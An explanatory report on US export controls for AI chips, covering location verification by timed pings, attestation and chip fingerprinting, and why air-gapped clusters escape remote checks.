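# Air-gapped AI systems and the limits of remote oversight of exported chips

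## What is an air-gapped AI cluster, and which chip controls are at stake?

An air-gapped AI cluster is a group of AI chips that work together on one task and have no network connection outside their own site. A large cluster holds many thousands of these chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. The United States restricts where the chips may go and who may have them, but it cannot post an inspector in every foreign data center, so officials and chip makers have turned to checks that run over a network. In these checks, a chip abroad proves its identity, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. The checks can't reach an air-gapped cluster, which may belong to a defense ministry with good reasons for staying offline or to a smuggler, and the two are hard to tell apart from a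 distance.

### The air gap and its degrees

A computer system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to outside networks. Under the definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the systems on either side of an air gap have no physical connection, and data crosses between them "only manually". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". The addition is sensible because a machine with a working radio can reach the internet without a cable.

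People also use the term more loosely. Many sites that their operators call isolated are private networks behind a firewall, a device or program that decides which traffic may pass. Outsiders cannot open a connection to the machines inside, but the network is still physically linked to the outside, and an administrator can let traffic through by changing a setting. TechTarget, a technology publisher, even counts systems that share one network as having a "logical" air gap if encryption and access rules separate them, though this does not meet the stricter definition. The difference matters for chip oversight because the operator of a firewalled site can let a location check through whenever it chooses.

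A one-way link, known as a data diode, isolates a site further. Its hardware can send data in only one direction, typically through an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A site can use an outbound diode to export logs without letting commands in, or an inbound diode to receive updates without letting secrets out. Neither setup can carry both a query and its reply.

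The most isolated sites move data only on physical media, such as a drive that someone carries in and plugs in. TechTarget further distinguishes systems that have their own physical environment from those that are only disconnected from the network and may share a rack with connected machines. Plugging in a network cable would end the second kind of isolation.

An air-gapped cluster can still train and run AI models. In training, engineers divide the computation among many chips. Each chip calculates small corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and the chips pool their corrections before the next step. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, so the links between chips must be extremely fast, but all the traffic stays inside the building. Once staff have brought in the software and training data, the cluster can train a model, and once a finished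 model's weights are on site, it can run the model for anyone on the internal network. The operator gives up remote maintenance, outside customers and fresh data from the web, though a courier can bring in some of that data on a drive.

Many organizations accept those drawbacks for lawful reasons. Classified work is the clearest example. In May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had installed OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud not connected to the internet, so that analysts could use it on secret material.

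Critical infrastructure is another example. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends separating the networks of computers that run physical processes, such as those in industrial plants, from the corporate network. Engineers originally designed these systems to work without outside connections. NIST says the separation is eroding because companies want remote access, data collection and cloud services, and it advises them to limit the number of connections that remain. A power company that runs AI models next to its control systems would therefore have a legitimate reason to isolate them, though it might well choose something less than a full air gap.

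Data-sovereignty rules, which require certain data to stay in a country or under its legal authority, are a weaker reason for an air gap because they seldom require one. But a government worried about a foreign supplier accessing its records may still prefer machines that the supplier cannot contact.

### What the United States controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for chips. It classifies chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Since October 2023, the stricter class, 3A090.a, has included chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with high performance per unit of area. Related classes cover servers and other products that contain such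 chips, so buyers cannot avoid the rules by ordering whole machines.

Whether a sale needs a license depends first on the destination. BIS rewrote the list of destinations in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had already stopped enforcing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license for three groups of countries on BIS's lists, including Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but sales there to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt. A separate rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective July 10, gives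 the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips.

The license requirement also depends on where the buyer is based. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that sales to a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, require a license wherever the company takes delivery. This includes, for example, sales to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm.

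A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, covering specific goods, their quantity, the recipient and the purpose. BIS can attach detailed conditions, as it does for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and ended the near-automatic refusal of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits. BIS now reviews these applications case by case, provided that the exporter certifies that several conditions are met. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must name remote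 users from China, Russia and several other countries.

The easier terms cover only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips going to a Chinese company's data center in a third country, and for chips sent on to China from another country. A Chinese firm could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s licensed for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

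The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for Chinese companies through this process between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Approved chips are not necessarily delivered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-center chips, which include the H200, to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Some advanced American chips are therefore in China lawfully rather than through smuggling, under conditions that somebody has to check.

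### How the law follows a chip

Few buyers deal with Nvidia directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the designer to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then to a few big distributors, and finally to small resellers scattered around the world. Diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow, can happen at any link. Smuggling is the familiar form, but a chip can also be diverted without being moved if its operator starts using it for a forbidden customer.

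US export controls legally continue to apply to a chip after every resale. Avellar and Grunewald cite the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods." Even a foreign reseller who has never been to the United States is liable for sending a controlled chip on without permission. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to items made entirely abroad with American technology, and General Prohibition 10 goes further. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that this provision forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. For a data center, that covers almost everything done with a chip between delivery and disposal.

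The regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", and Morgan Lewis identifies a July 2025 settlement, with a corporate penalty of $140 million, as the first that BIS based on this broader meaning. Exporters must investigate any warning signs they notice and may not deliberately stay ignorant. But the standard also protects the original sellers, because Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

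As a result, a chip remains subject to a legal duty wherever it goes, even though no record of its movements travels with it. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but it needs the Justice Department, and often an extradition, to put anyone on trial, and it needs foreign governments' help to examine a foreign reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking every chip through paperwork is not feasible, and they describe the agency's budget as small and its technology as outdated. These limits make it appealing to get information from the chip itself.

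### Where, who and what for

Avellar and Grunewald divide the checking of exported chips into three tasks: establishing where the chips are, who has or uses them, and what they are used for. Much of the confusion about air gaps comes from conflating these tasks. Knowing that a server is in a licensed building in Malaysia rules out one violation, but the building's owner could still have a hidden parent company in China, or an honest owner could have let in a forbidden customer. A permitted customer can also use the chips for a forbidden purpose. US rules bar uses connected with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but a cluster can switch from modeling the weather to modeling a missile without any visible change to the hardware.

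The warning signs for sellers that BIS published in May 2025, quoted by Morgan Lewis, include a customer who cannot give an installation address, which raises doubts about location, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, which raises doubts about users. To judge purpose, sellers have little beyond the customer's own declaration and its line of business, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of comparing the two as low. They rate on-site inspection and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's authenticated reply to a trusted server, as high. These ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the order is plausible because an inspector can confirm a chip's location by finding it there, while the software and data that make up its use leave no mark on the outside of the machine.

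### Holding a chip and renting one

These chip controls concern hardware that crosses a border and is then installed somewhere. Remote access means using chips in one country over a network from another, so no hardware moves. A company in Shanghai can rent time on a cluster in Malaysia, upload its data, train a model and download the weights while every chip stays at its licensed location.

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption for data centers that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS (2026) described the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipment.

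Renting chips and moving them differ in the evidence they leave as well as in law. A provider that rents out chips has to open an account, send a bill and carry the customer's traffic, all of which leaves records. An overseer who suspects that a prohibited customer is renting chips can ask the provider for those records, but one who suspects that the chips have moved needs evidence about the hardware.

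A full air gap prevents customers from renting a cluster remotely, but it also makes resale of the chips harder to detect. A customer in China could not use an isolated cluster in Malaysia over the internet, and would have to send people to the site with the data on drives and carry the results home. Isolation abroad therefore looks like a safeguard to a government worried mainly about cloud access. It offers no such protection if the cluster is already inside China, where users can work on site. Isolation also prevents a remote server from timing the chips' replies, so the operator could resell the hardware without failing a remote check. The protection against cloud access lasts only as long as the isolation does. An operator who declares a cluster offline can later connect it only to one private customer, and an overseer who relies on the chips' replies would notice no change.

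## How can an exported chip be checked from afar?

In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message (a ping) and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. A chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second cannot be far from the server, and an owner who puts a false address on the paperwork cannot make a distant chip reply that quickly.

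The method is older than the export controls on AI chips. Researchers developed most versions of it for cloud storage, so that customers could check that a provider had not moved their data abroad to save money. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapted it to exported chips. But most of the published schemes assume an opponent like a cloud company cutting its costs, which is much less formidable than a smuggling ring or an intelligence agency.

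### A signed reply

Timing alone would show only that some machine answered quickly. Attestation is used to check that the right chip answered the landmark. The chip proves its identity by signing a message with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the security specialist James Petrie points to public Nvidia documents that place the key on the chip's silicon, where it is very small and hard to remove.

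The landmark starts a check by sending the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took and checks the signature. The number has to be new because the operator could otherwise ship the chip elsewhere and have an ordinary computer at the licensed address send back an old signed reply. The exchange does not reveal what the chip is computing or for whom.

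An AI chip cannot handle the exchange alone, because it is specialized for arithmetic and relies on the server's central processor, or CPU, for networking. An undated plan for building such a system, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore has the AI chip sign the messages and the CPU pass them on, with the CPU unable to sign any itself. The owner must also cooperate, because firewalls normally block pings from outside and someone at the data center has to open a path to the landmarks.

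Under the same plan, the first landmark to make contact shares the chip's address with others near its claimed location. Each of them pings the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps only the shortest time, since congestion can only lengthen a delay. Each shortest time gives a circle around one landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The landmarks repeat the process over hours or days, and the system flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

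### From milliseconds to kilometers

The calculation behind each circle is short:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Dividing by two gives the one-way distance, because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 km away at the vacuum speed, or 200 km if the signal went through fiber.

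Internet traffic mostly runs through fiber, so the smaller circle is usually more realistic. But a radio or satellite link can be faster than fiber, while no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Assuming the vacuum speed is therefore safer, but it makes the test harder to pass. To prove that it is within 300 km, a chip must reply to the landmark within 3 milliseconds if the limit is based on fiber speed, or within 2 if it is based on vacuum speed. IAPS experimented with real ping times and concluded that the stricter test would often fail to confirm chips that were close enough, perhaps more than half the time.

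Even a chip at its declared location appears farther from the landmark than it is, because the landmark cannot separate travel time in the cable from processing time in the server. At fiber speed, each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the radius. The landmark could subtract the usual processing time, but an operator who found a way to sign faster could then move the chip farther away without being detected.

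Indirect cable routes add more delay. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. Delays between some nearby cities are worse. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. At fiber speed, 356 milliseconds gives a radius of 35,600 km, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

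A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but little can be inferred from a slow one. This is often enough for export controls, because an official may need to know only whether a chip could be in a forbidden country. Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao are about 600 km apart, so if signals travel at fiber speed, a chip that answers a landmark in Seoul within 6 milliseconds is not in Qingdao. The Polish city of Gdansk is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a chip would have to answer a landmark in Gdansk within 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS therefore thinks that several landmarks each would be enough for Africa or South America, but that parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe need one for every major city or subregion.

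System designers can shrink the circles by calibration. Landmarks ping one another over known distances to measure how far a signal typically travels in a given time on the local network. The implementation plan uses a curve that holds for about 95% of these measurements. Because it fails for the rest, the resulting estimate is more useful but less certain than one based on the physical limit.

### How precise the tests have been

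IAPS put the precision of timing methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. The implementation plan cites a European experiment with 80 landmarks that achieved a median error under 100 km, and an American one with 450 landmarks and similar precision. Both experiments come from research on locating ordinary networked computers.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried the timing on rented machines with GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips. Their first attempt, on a machine in Sofia, used 30 reference points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

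Alpay and Alpay got much better results with a denser network. For a machine containing a B200, a data-center chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 169 measuring devices around the world reported response times. The closest device got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km. Combining the circles placed it within 44 km of the data center the provider had named. One device reported a reply that seemed faster than physically possible because the device's registered position was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A machine with an older V100 chip had no usable device as close, and the same method placed it only within 270 km of its declared site.

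Those distances are good enough to tell Malaysia from China. However, the devices timed replies from an open network port on the host machine, and the GPU did not sign them. The experiment shows how well the timing can work, but a smuggling check would also need the GPU's signature.

Engineers have also tried the signed version, on a smaller scale. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a working system might not need its own buildings or hardware.

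### How pings compare with other methods

GPS is a far more precise alternative. A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, to within about 3 meters under good conditions. But the signals often fail to penetrate data center walls, and the verifier has to trust the position the equipment reports. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that feeds a receiver false ones. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer authenticated signals, which the implementation plan suggests as a supplement near borders, but the owner would have to install an antenna. Internet addresses and nearby wireless networks also give a location, but they are about as easy to fake as GPS signals.

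The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It rates each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods are physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and three types of geolocation (GPS, network-based methods and pings). Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

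Avellar and Grunewald view one of the rejected methods, random return requests, more favorably and rate its effectiveness as high. Under this method, an owner must ship a chosen chip to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two. But Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could send in a replica or swap the serial numbers, which is the kind of security problem that CSET counts against a method. Their rating would make more sense if the embassy powered up the chip and had it sign a challenge.

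CSET compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, so the ranking is hard to dispute within the range of conditions CSET considered. The number of diverted chips found is less certain, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%.

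CSET describes the cost of a ping-based system as "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip's basic functions, at under $1 million, and the cost of the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the second figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. In 2024, IAPS expected set-up and several years of operation to cost less than $1 million in total. All of these figures come from the same institute, and they leave out the salaries of the investigators who would follow up alarms. Still, the sums are small compared with the chip makers' profits, so the cost of the servers is unlikely to be the obstacle.

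Proposals differ on who should run the location checks. Avellar and Grunewald give the job to the chip makers. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid possible conflicts of interest. It also wants a single organization to track where each chip is supposed to be, however often the chip changes hands. This record is needed because a ping can show that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but not whether it belongs there. CSET would also let companies choose their own methods during a trial period before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

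CSET's assessment of pings is favorable but heavily qualified. Pings would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but the method has "significant shortcomings" that the researchers think the policy debate has neglected. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling pings would deter.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* is more critical. It argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities, and that a chip's location means little without knowing whom the chip serves. The first objection is weaker now that Nvidia has built optional software that infers a chip's location from the delay to Nvidia's own servers, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports. But even more precise timing would not show whom the chip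 serves.

### Falsified timing and stolen keys

An operator can easily delay a chip's replies, which enlarges the circle in which the chip might be. The implementation plan treats this as self-defeating, because a chip that might be anywhere looks suspicious. AI Frontiers likewise calls an implausibly wide range of locations a red flag. IAPS is less confident, and its argument is better for chips near a border. To pass off a chip in Kaliningrad as being in Gdansk, an operator needs only about 100 km of extra uncertainty. Ordinary network trouble can produce that much, so the verifier would find it hard to tell cheating from a bad connection.

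IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An adversary with good infrastructure can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmark calculates distance using ordinary fiber speeds. Using the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but more chips whose locations are reported truthfully then fail the test. It does not help if the adversary has taken over the landmarks. In another study that IAPS cites, control of a third of the landmarks was enough to shift the result by about 700 km.

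The defenses are mostly simple. A verifier can put more landmarks near the places that matter, set a maximum reply time beyond which a chip counts as unverified, and keep a registry of where each chip should be. It can also watch for changes in reply times. A chip that has always replied in 5 milliseconds but starts taking 9 may have moved, or the data center may just have changed its internet provider.

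IAPS expects these measures to deter companies that are very afraid of being caught, and probably also better-funded ones that still want to avoid it. If a government doesn't care about being caught, IAPS expects the measures to raise its costs and occasionally catch it. It compares the system to a spam filter, which people keep using even though a determined sender can get past it. The comparison is fair for small-time smugglers, but it is less reassuring for a shipment of thousands of chips, where one success is worth a great deal of effort.

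A stolen key is a more basic problem because it separates the chip's identity from the chip. If someone extracts the key and installs it in another device at the licensed address, that device can sign every challenge on time while the real chip works elsewhere, because the landmark locates only the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the security system that holds these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has. Petrie says that extraction would take highly specialized tools. Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler would probably have to repeat the work for every chip, which makes this a more plausible worry with states than with resellers.

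### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks, since manufacturing leaves small differences between any two GPUs of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a way to distinguish devices with the same hardware and software through a web browser, by measuring slight speed differences among the processing units in their GPUs. This approach is attractive for location checks because the quirks are spread throughout the working chip, leaving no short secret to copy.

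Under this proposal, the verifier runs a test program on a chip many times before the chip is sold, using a different starting number each time, and records the results. After export, a landmark sends the chip one of these numbers, and the chip runs the program again with that number and returns the result. The landmark compares the result with its records and times the reply as before. Each number is used only once, so an answer stored from an earlier check is useless.

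The test program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. Each unit waits for a short time set by the starting number, then tries to read the counter and raise it by one. The values the units read show the order in which they reached the counter. This order differs from chip to chip, and the differences are largely repeatable.

Tee and Happel tested this fingerprinting on 24 rented H200 chips, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. The chips were all the same model, which makes them harder to tell apart. But a real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and near matches become more likely as the collection grows. Tee and Happel expect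 that a larger fleet would need more recorded runs per chip. They also leave open whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

Alpay and Alpay provide a little of the missing evidence on stability. Their fingerprint maps how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory, and it hardly changed during six hours at full load. It also perfectly distinguished two GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Because these are different products, Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the result does not show that the method can distinguish chips of the same model.

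Timing is a serious problem for using fingerprints instead of keys. One run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, over a thousand times as long as the 2-millisecond reply in the example above. If the running time varied by only 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km at fiber speed. An operator who made the program run slightly faster could hide a move of similar length. Tee and Happel recognize the problem and list consistent timing among their requirements, along with proof that nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to answer in its place. They suggest keeping several different test programs in reserve, so that a smuggler who defeated one could not be sure of defeating the next.

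For now, fingerprints look more useful as a second check on identity than as the timed reply itself. A landmark could time a quick signature made with the key and request a fingerprint separately, but this would be somewhat less secure because the two responses might come from different machines. Either way, the operator has to let the chip respond. Alpay and Alpay note that a host with physical control of the machine can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

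## Why does a disconnected cluster drop out of view, and what does its silence show?

An operator who disconnects a cluster from outside networks ends every remote check at once and loses no computing power. A chip needs electricity, cooling, a host server and driver software to compute, and staff can install the software from a drive. IAPS cites a familiar example of a remote check, the registers that mobile networks use against phone theft. Each phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network rejects any phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. A blocked phone is nearly useless because its owner wanted it for the network, but an AI chip with no network can still do most of what its owner bought it for.

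### What disconnection cuts off

Nvidia collects telemetry, or data about the state and use of its chips, through a service called Fleet Intelligence. When Nvidia presented the service in December 2025, it said that using it was optional and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to stream readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia confirms the identity of each GPU through another online service. If a cluster has no outside connection, Nvidia receives neither the readings nor the proof of identity.

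The chip works without the agent. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, a single command deletes the agent's login credentials, after which it sends nothing until someone enrolls it again. The agent also has an offline mode, which collects readings for a chosen period and saves them to ordinary data files on the machine. A courier could take those files to an overseer, but the operator would handle them first and could edit or invent them unless the chip had signed them.

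Location pings fail for a simpler reason, which is that the landmark server's message never arrives.

Software activation gives Nvidia little control over a disconnected chip. Many commercial programs stop working without activation, but Nvidia requires licenses only for drivers that let virtual machines use its GPUs, and a cluster that devotes whole chips to one training job can do without those drivers. Customers who need the licenses can get them offline. Nvidia's guide to the system describes a license server in the customer's own data center, "fully disconnected" from the company's portal. An administrator downloads the licenses elsewhere and loads them by hand. An air-gapped machine can also read its license from a local file.

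These arrangements leave some traces. The files for newer versions of the on-site license server expire after three years, so somebody has to return to the portal about that often. According to Nvidia's licensing terms, some chips, including one version of the H200, come with a five-year software subscription that the buyer can activate with the chip's serial number. If an unexpected customer activated a serial number, investigators would have a lead. But the person activating the subscription may be far from the chip, and a smuggler can use free software instead. A chip that misses an update can also keep running the old version.

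A disconnected cluster has no remote customers, so it produces no new customer records for a cloud provider. The older records still exist, however. If a provider had been billing customers for 4,000 chips and stopped, an investigator could ask what happened to the chips.

Outsiders can also look for machines without anyone's cooperation by sending messages to public internet addresses and recording any replies. Some companies do this continuously and publish the results. Scanning finds only machines that accept connections from the open internet, which a well-run training cluster rarely does, so it is a weak source of information even about connected sites and cannot detect air-gapped ones.

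Chips also send no signals in transit or storage. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings work only once a chip is installed in a networked data center, so they cannot reveal a diversion on the way there. Every exported chip therefore goes through a silent period, and a smuggler who diverts it then never has to disconnect anything.

### Silence as evidence

IAPS counts a chip as suspicious if it has never reported its location, or if it used to report and has stopped. That is a reasonable ground for asking questions, but silence has many innocent causes. The chip may be in a lawful air-gapped cluster. A firewall or network setting may also block a ping to Nvidia's telemetry server, as Nvidia warns in its troubleshooting advice. An operator may even deliberately run the command that stops the agent for an ordinary purpose that Nvidia lists, such as taking a machine out of service or tracing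 a fault.

Retired chips add to the total. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of hardware and memory failures. If nobody removed the failed chips from the records, they would make up about 1.8% of the fleet after four years, not counting any working chips that owners had retired as obsolete.

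A missing reply is stronger evidence of diversion when fewer lawful chips are silent. In an invented example, smugglers have diverted 500 of 10,000 exported chips, and all 500 are silent. If 10% of the 9,500 lawful chips are also silent, that adds 950, and the chance that any one silent chip is diverted is 500 ÷ 1,450, or about 34%. If only 1% of the lawful chips are silent, that adds 95, and the chance rises to 500 ÷ 595, or about 84%.

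The general formula, when every diverted chip is silent, is:

chance that a silent chip is diverted = d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × q)

Here d is the share of all chips that smugglers have diverted, and q is the share of lawful chips that are silent. The table shows the result for several invented values.

| Lawful chips that are silent | If 5% of all chips are diverted | If 1% of all chips are diverted |
|---|---|---|
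| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 34% | 9% |
| 1% | 84% | 50% |

Rules can change how many lawful chips stay silent, though an overseer cannot directly change the share of chips that are diverted. How many lawful chips are silent now is uncertain. Nvidia's *Overview and prerequisites* for Mission Control, its software for running large clusters, recommends an air-gapped installation for most deployments. It also advises installers to assume that a site is air-gapped unless they have confirmed that it can reach the internet. The document does not count sites, and it uses "air-gapped" loosely, for any cluster without outbound internet access. Many operators of such clusters could open a path to a landmark server if they had to. Still, the advice suggests that if no rule required them to do so, the share of lawful chips that stay silent would be much higher than 1%.

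The calculation also treats each chip separately, whereas real chips tend to go silent together. IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. If 2,000 chips in one building stop replying in the same minute, the most likely cause is a network failure, and a phone call may be enough to check. A network failure is unlikely to explain why 2,000 chips that went through one reseller have never replied.

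A phone call is a sensible first step because accusations based on technical faults would soon discredit the whole system. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about AI treaties between states. It recommends testing a system first to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of error or malice. Export controls need something similar, although one side writes the rules and the operator may have little say in them.

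### A register and a list of offline sites

An overseer can notice that a chip is missing only if it knows which chips should reply. That requires a register of where each chip is supposed to be, and IAPS's version would also list each chip's serial number and buyer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the records BIS already has are not enough. License applications and export filings show the total that exporters have shipped over time, but not what is in a building today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS does require such logs, and twice-yearly reports, from the foreign data centers it has approved in advance under its validated end-user program.

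The register would soon be out of date unless owners had a duty to report changes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Interpreting a chip's silence would require reports of more events, including installation, failure, retirement and disconnection. If the register also listed expected installation dates, a chip that left the factory in March and had not replied by September would stand out from those still in a warehouse. The weak point is resale abroad. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all re-exporters and foreign governments would cooperate.

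Operators of lawful air-gapped clusters could then declare them, which would make silence from the remaining chips stronger evidence of diversion. In the example with 950 silent lawful chips, suppose 900 are at declared offline sites. That leaves 50 unexplained lawful chips and the 500 diverted ones, so the chance that an unexplained silent chip is diverted rises from 34% to 91%.

Sellers could make some of these declarations before delivery. Google, for example, sells an appliance made to run without a connection. The *GDC air-gapped Appliance Restricted Destination List* bars its export, without Google's written approval, to countries for which advanced AI chips need a license. The seller of such a machine knows before delivery that it may never reply to a ping, and could tell the keeper of the register.

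But a smuggler can make the same declaration. Suppose that smugglers declare 400 of their 500 chips as part of an offline cluster and nobody visits the site. The declared sites now cover 1,300 chips, of which 31% are diverted, and only 100 diverted chips remain among those whose silence is unexplained. The exemption has allowed most of the smuggled chips to go silent without raising suspicion.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that its flexible options, such as periodic on-site audits, protect air-gapped data centers. This approach is sound if the audits take place, but in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says of today's in-person inspections that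 "those don't really happen." An offline exemption would be harder to abuse if it took effect only after a first visit rather than on filing, but it would then delay lawful projects whenever inspectors were scarce.

### What isolation costs an operator

Isolation is much more expensive for some users than for others, so some diverters may still choose it. The largest cost is the loss of remote customers. A full air gap would end the business of a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia has also begun to press neoclouds for data. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its telemetry service. If one of them went silent, it would break its supplier's terms as well as arouse suspicion.

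Updating a disconnected cluster is slower but still possible. For Mission Control, staff download the software on a connected machine, bundle it and take it to the site. The site must already have an internal store of software packages, which Nvidia does not provide, and engineers must set each server to fetch packages from it instead of the internet. Nvidia's *Air-Gapped Deployment*, a guide to installing its Run:ai software, likewise tells staff to prepare the files and transfer them offline. This means extra work for skilled staff, but Nvidia has written tools and instructions for it because many lawful customers want them.

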